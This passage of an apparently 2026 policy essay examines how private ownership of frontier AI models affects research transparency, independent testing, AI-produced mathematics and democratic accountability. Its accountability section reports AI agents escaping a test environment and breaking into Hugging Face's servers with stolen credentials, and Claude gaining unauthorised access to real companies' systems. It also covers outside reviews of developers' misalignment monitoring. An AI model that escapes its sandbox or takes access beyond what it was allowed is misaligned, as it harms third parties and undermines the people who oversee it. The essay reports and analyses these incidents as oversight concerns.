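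More recent figures suggest that industry's share of new AI PhDs has at least stopped growing. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 32% into academia. The number of new PhDs had risen 22% in two years, while industry's share stayed flat. The same summary states that academia took all of the growth, which cannot be true if industry's share did not fall. Either way, academia is not running out of AI researchers. Which researchers universities lose may matter more than how many, since *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) finds that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to leave, and that their later work tends to be less novel and less influential.

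Akcigit and colleagues also find that researchers who move permanently from academia to industry write 65% fewer papers a year and obtain 530% more patents than similar researchers who change jobs within academia. The increase in patents is from a low base, and the chance of patenting anything in a given year rises by only six percentage points.

By 2019, industry employed 68% of AI researchers but produced about 32% of AI papers. The average academic therefore wrote roughly four and a half times as many papers as the average industry researcher, up from about two and a half times as many around 2000.

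None of this proves that companies suppress papers, since people hired to improve a product may never write one. The figures also end before ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence about the current race. More direct evidence comes from Stanford HAI, which reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter count, training dataset size or training duration for several of their largest models. Other researchers can read about what these models do but not how the companies made them.

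### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular attempt to score this kind of secrecy. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Companies could submit their own reports, and the team collected public information on the six scored companies that did not.

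| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

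The average for all 13 companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of this 17-point drop occurred because the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so it does not reflect lost transparency alone. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped from 74% to 30%, which probably lowered scores too, since companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

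Open weights give researchers only limited help. On the index, the five open-weight developers averaged about 50 and the eight closed ones about 35, but the open-weight average falls to about 39 without IBM. The score of Mistral, which Europeans often present as the open alternative, fell 37 points in a year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

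### Testing a model without permission

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards has to request things the developer forbids, which the developer's software cannot easily distinguish from misuse. The developer can close the account, ending the experiment, and in principle it can sue. Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms prohibit using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A scientist who trains a small model on those outputs to study distillation may not know whether the terms prohibit it. Tan and colleagues argue that such restrictions can limit independent evaluation and attempts to reproduce results. That is a reasonable reading of the contracts, but it does not establish how many studies researchers have abandoned because of them.

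The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith. One of the index's indicators covers this, but as Wan and colleagues define it, a company earns the point by disclosing its policy on legal action against such researchers. The disclosure is useful to researchers before they start, but it doesn't protect them. To do that, a company would also have to rule out suspending their accounts, because most researchers are much more likely to lose access than to be sued.

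### The companies' replies

Developers give scientists a good deal of help. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups, and OpenAI runs its own programmes. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten access programmes that were open in September 2026, including six from frontier developers. Six of the ten provide seats or credits for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. These let researchers ask the models more questions, but do not by themselves give access to the models' inner workings.

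Some of this help is also held up before it reaches researchers. The public terms of eight or nine of the ten programmes, depending on who coded them, did not make clear that a winner could start work without further approval from their institution. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace and asked the university whether student researchers could use it. Eighteen days later, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is a single case, and the university caused the delay, not the developer.

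Security is the strongest argument against releasing weights, because a company can cancel an account but cannot take back a file that someone has copied. Yet researchers can study weights without possessing them. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The work might take place in a sealed environment on the developer's machines, which only the results can leave. This addresses most of the worry about theft, but the developer still decides who gets access and probably knows what the researchers are looking for.

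Disclosure can also cost companies money, especially when it covers training data. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one lawsuit for $1.5 billion during a wave of copyright litigation over training. A company that published a full list of its sources would give future plaintiffs evidence. Publishing details of its architecture and training methods would directly help its competitors. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM sells to other businesses and is not competing for the top of the rankings. None of this justifies withholding how much the training data overlaps with tests, since a developer could publish that without naming any sources.

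### What OLMo can and cannot show

Fully open models avoid most of these obstacles. The main example is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Others include Pythia, Marin and a national model from a Swiss public consortium. With OLMo, researchers can do every experiment in the table of access levels. For example, they can search the training data for a test question, or resume training from an earlier checkpoint with different text.

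Researchers can do much of this on four H100 chips. The 32 billion weights of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on one H100. Researchers can also train a small model from scratch. By the usual formula, a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens needs 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which four H100s at 30% of their maximum speed would finish in about six days. A university group can repeat this training many times, changing one thing each time, which no outsider can do with a frontier model.

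Grok 4 took about 800,000 times as many operations as the small model, so results from the small model may not hold for it. Benchmark scores offer some encouragement that a small model can be worth studying, since Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so similar scores don't establish that findings about one apply to the other.

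Researchers can test some findings from small models on closed frontier models. Suppose experiments showed that a small model reliably recalls a fact only if the fact occurs at least 200 times in its training text, and that this threshold falls steadily as models get larger. Researchers could train models of several sizes, extend the trend and predict which facts a frontier model should know, using counts from public web text in place of the secret training data. They could then test the prediction through the API. If it failed, they would learn that the trend stops holding at some point.

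Findings about internal mechanisms are harder to carry over to closed models, because a closed model's answers do not show how it arrived at them. Large open-weight models are the better substitute for this work. Mozilla estimates that they lag closed models by about four months, so researchers who can wait that long can study a model of roughly the same ability. The cost of chips is often a bigger obstacle to such research than secrecy. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle for questions about training data, because the large open-weight releases leave out the data too.

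Small models help least with behaviour that appears only in long, difficult tasks. If a model can work coherently for only an hour, researchers cannot use it to study what a better model does in its tenth hour of work. They also cannot use any substitute to determine whether a particular product is safe, because that depends on the product's own filters, instructions and final rounds of training. For that, they need the version of the product that customers use.

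## Scientific results produced with private models

Scientists also use frontier models in research on subjects other than AI, and the companies that build the best models can use them before anyone else. Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of how this affects other scientists. They may want to check a result, repeat the work behind it, understand it, or decide which question to ask next, and private ownership of the model affects these activities very differently.

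### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training a new internal model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems by 21 September. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, still without releasing the model. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it.

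OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, and solutions to special cases for another 27% of the 372.

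The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this compute at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. At least one major result used a different procedure and probably cost far more. Many mathematics departments could still afford $17,000 for a problem they cared about, but in October they could not buy access to the model.

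### What a proof checker settles

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so outsiders can run it without the model.

They do have to make sure that the code proves the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

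aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but would reject any proof. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who hears that nearly half the papers have "machine-checked proofs" could easily assume that the code checks the main theorem in each of them.

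Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. One of OpenAI's biggest results, about the Riemann zeta function, has a formal statement of nine lines. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, the essential definitions alone took about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

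Checking large proofs also requires large computers. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem. The code used up the memory on the author's machine, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It is a little awkward for a company to supply the equipment for checking its own claim, but other organisations also own computers of this size.

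The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well outside checking can work. The hypothesis, from 1859, specifies where the zeta function is zero, which determines how much the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number. OpenAI's October result limited this difference to roughly x to the power 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly the square root of x. For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million, ignoring smaller factors.

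On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. None of these checks required access to Claude.

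Papers without Lean code still need human referees, and a mistake in one can invalidate others that depend on it. OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, for example, relies on two other new results from the same release. But the tools for formal checking are spreading quickly. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers.

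### Repeating the work

A correct proof does not show how well the model works or how it found the answer. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training, procedure or failure rate, and that its account "would never pass peer review". The complaint is fair except about the failure rate, since OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried.

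Nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them about setting up an external board. They chose to be independent instead. AGMAI accepts no payment from AI companies and has no power over their decisions. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians.

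| What AGMAI asked companies to publish | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| The time taken and estimated cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean code with about 45% of the papers |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |

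These gaps matter little to someone who only wants to use a theorem, but a lot to someone who wants to know what the model can do. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45%, about five times the rate in October. Perhaps the October problems were harder, or the earlier list contained more problems that suited the model. Testing the model on a new list could help explain the difference, but only OpenAI could run it. Outside scientists therefore never had the ability to repeat the work, which they have with commercial models until the provider retires the version they tested.

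Publishing every prompt would not solve this, because a prompt is of little use without the model it was written for. Other mathematicians can look for their own proof of the same theorem, perhaps with a different model, but they would learn very little about OpenAI's system by finding one.

### Understanding 17 million lines

Mathematicians normally expect anyone who publishes a paper to understand its argument and take responsibility for it. Printed at 40 lines a page, the first version of the Riemann proof would fill 425,000 pages, and the shorter version would fill 1,900. A computer can check either version, but people learn little about prime numbers from that check.

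Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". Aaronson (2026) has no doubt in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all these papers could do new things with them, some of them practical. This is the best argument for publishing results before anyone understands them, because thousands of specialists can then start working on them, while a company might have only a few people who know the field.

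Universities are well placed to turn verified AI proofs into readable mathematics, but they have rarely rewarded this work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends giving credit for it. The report also recommends that the profession attach less importance to being first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort.

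Private ownership of AI models restricts understanding mainly by influencing which results get funding and attention. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. AGMAI wants companies to pay for such work but existing non-profit institutions to decide who gets the money. Otherwise a company could choose the problems and also decide which answers mathematicians spend the next few years studying.

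In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that rushing it would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting harm. If thousands of later proofs rely on a badly chosen definition, they will all need repair.

### Who chooses the questions

Only the owner of an unreleased model can put questions to it. OpenAI decided which 4,000 problems to try and how much compute to spend on them. AGMAI asked companies to explain how they choose problems, and said that companies would ideally stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

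The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the release, writing that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson finds this absurd and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those strange identities. The complaint is weak as an objection to the theorems, because a true and interesting theorem is worth having whoever chose the problem.

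One objection to how companies produce results with private models is that scientists cannot predict what these few companies will solve next, which makes it hard to plan a career. A doctoral student may spend three years on a problem that a company's model then solves in an afternoon, without warning. The Harvard report recommends giving credit for independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with AI results. It also suggests that departments consider accepting job applications that don't mention future research plans.

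Outsiders can sometimes set the questions that private models attempt. In the first round of First Proof, specialists wrote ten research-level problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains an internal model's attempts at all ten. For the second round, the organisers require access and transparency from any company that wants to take part, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. This is a good arrangement, and companies have reason to accept it because success brings them publicity. However, it covers only a handful of problems, and a company that dislikes the conditions can decline to take part.

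### Laboratories have no proof checker

If a private model proposes a molecule to slow the growth of a tumour, no program can confirm that the molecule works. Someone has to make it and test it in cells, then in animals and eventually in patients. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that proof establishes claims in mathematics, whereas the empirical sciences depend on physical experiments.

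Unpublished failures matter much more in laboratory research than in mathematics. A correct proof by OpenAI's model remains correct even though the model failed to solve thousands of other problems, but a laboratory success may be a false positive. For example, a company might test 1,000 molecules, of which 10 work. If its test detects 80% of those that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that do not, it will find 8 good molecules and about 50 bad ones, so only 14% of its successes are real. If the company publishes only the 58 successes, readers may think the evidence is far stronger than it is.

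Other laboratories can repeat the tests, but this takes months and costs money for every molecule. They would also like to know why the model chose these molecules and whether the relevant data was already in its training set. King wants AI systems for science to keep complete records of where their results come from. Adam, a robot scientist that King's group built to study yeast genes, shows what such records could contain. It represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each. A company could run a much more capable system in the same way and keep all its records private.

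In May 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a specialised model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, in *Nature* without releasing its code. Other scientists could use the model only through a website with a daily limit. In response to protests from many scientists, the company released the code in November and let academics request the weights for non-commercial research, though it still decided who qualified.

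### Who gets the best tools, and what Europe offers

A company's head start can be short. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes results from an internal version of Astra, whose solutions would have cost about $2,000 in tokens at the company's public prices for another model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September, so other mathematicians waited about a month. In October, OpenAI stated that it was working on a responsible release of its newer model, which it had begun training less than six weeks before it published the 722 manuscripts. But at that speed, mathematicians who are a month behind may find that someone else has already solved the problem.

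Once a model is released, researchers' access to it depends on money and on what their university allows. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin worries that mathematicians with frontier models now compete with colleagues who have none, and that the models' uneven abilities favour some fields over others. According to Capucci (2026), AGMAI told companies that they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access than by solving problems for them. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that the Leiden Declaration calls for a more level playing field between academia and companies, partly through public funding. These accounts come from people who know the field well, but they do not measure how many researchers lack access or what those researchers would have discovered with it.

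Europe has many mathematicians, and five of AGMAI's nine members hold posts at European institutions. To give European scientists better tools, the European Commission launched a pilot of the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. RAISE is a virtual institute meant to bring together computing, data, researchers and funding. The pilot received €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which ends in 2027. Any expansion therefore depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

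At $1.15 to the euro and $2 per chip-hour, €107 million would rent about 7,000 chips for a year. That is under 1% of what OpenAI used on average in 2025, and RAISE also has to pay for people and data. The money is far too little to build a frontier model, but it would pay for extensive use of one. Even at the higher estimate of $4 million each, RAISE could pay for about thirty exercises the size of OpenAI's October release. European scientists could choose the problems and publish all the failures if a company sold them access to a good enough model.

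Published results also reduce Europe's dependence in one respect, because a company can close an account but cannot take back a theorem that others have read and checked. European mathematicians can use the Riemann proof indefinitely without paying Anthropic. They have no guarantee of access to the next result, because companies generally have no duty to publish what their models find. A company has little reason to hide a theorem that brings it publicity, but a promising drug may be worth far more to it if kept secret.

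## Who decides what powerful models may do

The companies that own frontier models decide when to release them, who may use them and for what. These decisions also affect people who never agreed to them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task.

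Democratic accountability means that those who hold power must inform and answer to the public, which can impose consequences through its institutions. In the 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens divided accountability into three steps: the powerful explain what they did, someone questions and judges them, and they may face consequences. If any step is missing, the other two achieve little.

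### The release of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic let METR test Claude Mythos 5 before releasing it in June 2026. METR is a non-profit organisation that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

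The decision to release the model was Anthropic's. Other people could respond to it in different ways.

| Who | Information | Judgement | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | What Anthropic publishes and journalists uncover | Public debate | Stop buying, or vote for politicians who promise new laws |
| Legislators | Testimony and documents that they can demand | Hearings and debates on bills | New laws, usually long after the release |
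| Courts | Evidence from both sides, once someone sues | Whether the company broke existing law | Damages, or an order to stop |
| Investors | Financial filings and meetings with managers | Mostly whether the release will make money | Withhold money or sell shares |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever Anthropic agrees to share | Expert assessment of the risks | Publish criticism or stop cooperating |

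Outside evaluators know the most about the model but have the weakest sanctions, and legislators, who can change the law, depend on others for technical evidence. Tran calls the missing connection "authoritative corrigibility", meaning that evidence of a problem can reach a body that can demand a response and have the problem corrected. European voters are even further from these decisions, because they elect neither Congress nor the president and must rely on the AI Act and their own regulators.

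How companies use unreleased models also matters, and rules that apply only to releases would not cover it. An unreleased model can still write code, run experiments and get into other people's computers, as happened to Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a model called "Model 2" that the company was using only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

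### What outsiders can find out

Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. In October, three METR researchers reviewed the part about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

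Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would conclude.

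METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

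Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. This is a good reason, since a faster race could itself be dangerous. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can examine. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science is too young for this. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Other researchers need to see the evidence to develop them. A regulator could at least see all the evidence without passing it on to competitors.

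Outside evaluators are gaining more access to the evidence. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis the METR staff publish. These terms are better than those of the misalignment review.

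In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority it gives them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. This comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could publish this finding but could not order Anthropic to act on it.

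But even weak outside scrutiny can turn up problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic might not have found without METR's request. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

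Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their letter, they write that Balesni was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing materials, and that they fear how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has made employees less willing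 to disagree openly.

OpenAI has not published the messages or named the exact rules they allegedly broke, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But the company should not be the only judge of whether sharing information was wrong when that information concerns safety and the recipient is an evaluator it invited. Employees at other companies will have noticed the dismissals, whatever the reason for them. A public authority that heard such disputes in confidence could protect both the secrets and the employees.

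### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a standard for judging companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability.

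OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress towards these limits by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text before the later rounds of training. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then over a long text

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, while a probability of one in four would give a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as acknowledging that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures.

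Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but finds three problems with using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, and developers could easily game it. It would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that comes later, because perplexity does not register any of the abilities a model gains in that stage.

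Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, finds that open-weight models with the same perplexity became more capable over time at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier. If the same held for closed models, a strict cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. An advance that now takes a year would take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months given the uncertainty in the estimate. Ivanov is not sure that the result carries over to closed models, and developers facing a cap would presumably put more effort into everything it leaves out. A delay of this size would still be substantial, and a limit that also covered later training could slow progress more.

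A good measure would let outsiders compare companies, but it would not settle who decides where the limits lie or whether the safeguards are adequate. In Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Companies can withdraw such commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that Anthropic dropped its promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, which may be true, but a limit does little to constrain a company that can lift it when it becomes inconvenient.

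Companies that set limits together also face a legal problem. In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, because such agreements tend to harm customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers may well lose. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers reason to worry about any joint pause. Such legal risk is probably why Kaplan writes of developers using the measure "individually".

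Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman argued that safety work did not need to wait for one. A waiver would make a slowdown easier, but it would also let a few companies decide together how fast everyone gets better AI. They could use safety as a pretext to protect their profits. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid both problems, and voters could replace the lawmakers who wrote it.

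### The leaked bill and the money

Companies have considerable influence over what such a law would contain. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and federal rules would override some state laws.

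The burden of proof matters most here. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a "release gate", at which a regulator would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a risky model, and could first require more tests or better safeguards. METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. With a release gate, a regulator could have delayed the model because of this uncertainty. Under Anthropic's draft, the uncertainty would have helped the company, because a government would struggle to prove that a model is about to cause a catastrophe without knowing what the model can do.

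The stricter standard has some merit. An official who can block releases could favour one company over another or punish one that had annoyed the president, and a court hearing would make this harder. But a judge could review a decision to block a release even if the government did not have to prove an imminent catastrophe.

Mowshowitz found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the federal bill it was based on. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he did not find it clearly better than no law at all. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and the company told The Next Web that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei listed decisions that had cost the company money. It had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular,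 backed export controls, refused to sell to Chinese companies and built strict safeguards against biological weapons. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get "harshly criticized basically every day". This seems right, but criticism is more effective when people can read a bill before it leaks.

Lobbying is cheap for companies this large. In 2025, the latest full year, OpenAI disclosed spending about $3 million on US federal lobbying, enough to pay for roughly 100 minutes of its cloud computing that year. Anthropic also disclosed about $3 million, and Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, disclosed about $26 million.

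Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee whose backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It favours light federal rules and opposes a patchwork of state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more regulation. Both sides acted legally, and their money partly supported opposing aims. But most people who will live with the results cannot spend on this scale, and Europeans cannot vote in US elections.

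### When a company refuses the government

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government clashed over which of them could decide how the military uses Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

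On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Such a designation can keep military contractors from using a supplier's products in their defence work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department the same day. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

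The government has a serious argument. Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how the armed forces fight, and the courts judge whether their decisions are lawful, but nobody elected Amodei. If software suppliers could each veto uses they disliked, national defence would depend on the consciences of a few chief executives, who might next time object to a use that most voters support.

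Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up. Agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of data about Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company also considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On this view, its refusal protected people from a use that Congress had never properly debated.

How far a refusal like this escapes democratic control depends on whether the government can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, so Anthropic had no veto. It had turned down a customer, with considerable harm to itself, and started a public argument that legislators could take up. If only Anthropic had been able to supply the technology, the government would have had to accept its decision, and the objection about unelected chief executives would be much stronger.

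The government's response also went further than ending a contract. Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but only a state can discourage thousands of other companies from dealing with that supplier. Such pressure could make every developer afraid to refuse anything, so it mattered that Anthropic could go to court. Still, a company's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, because the next chief executive could quickly reverse it and customers might never find out.

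### Power that someone happens to use well

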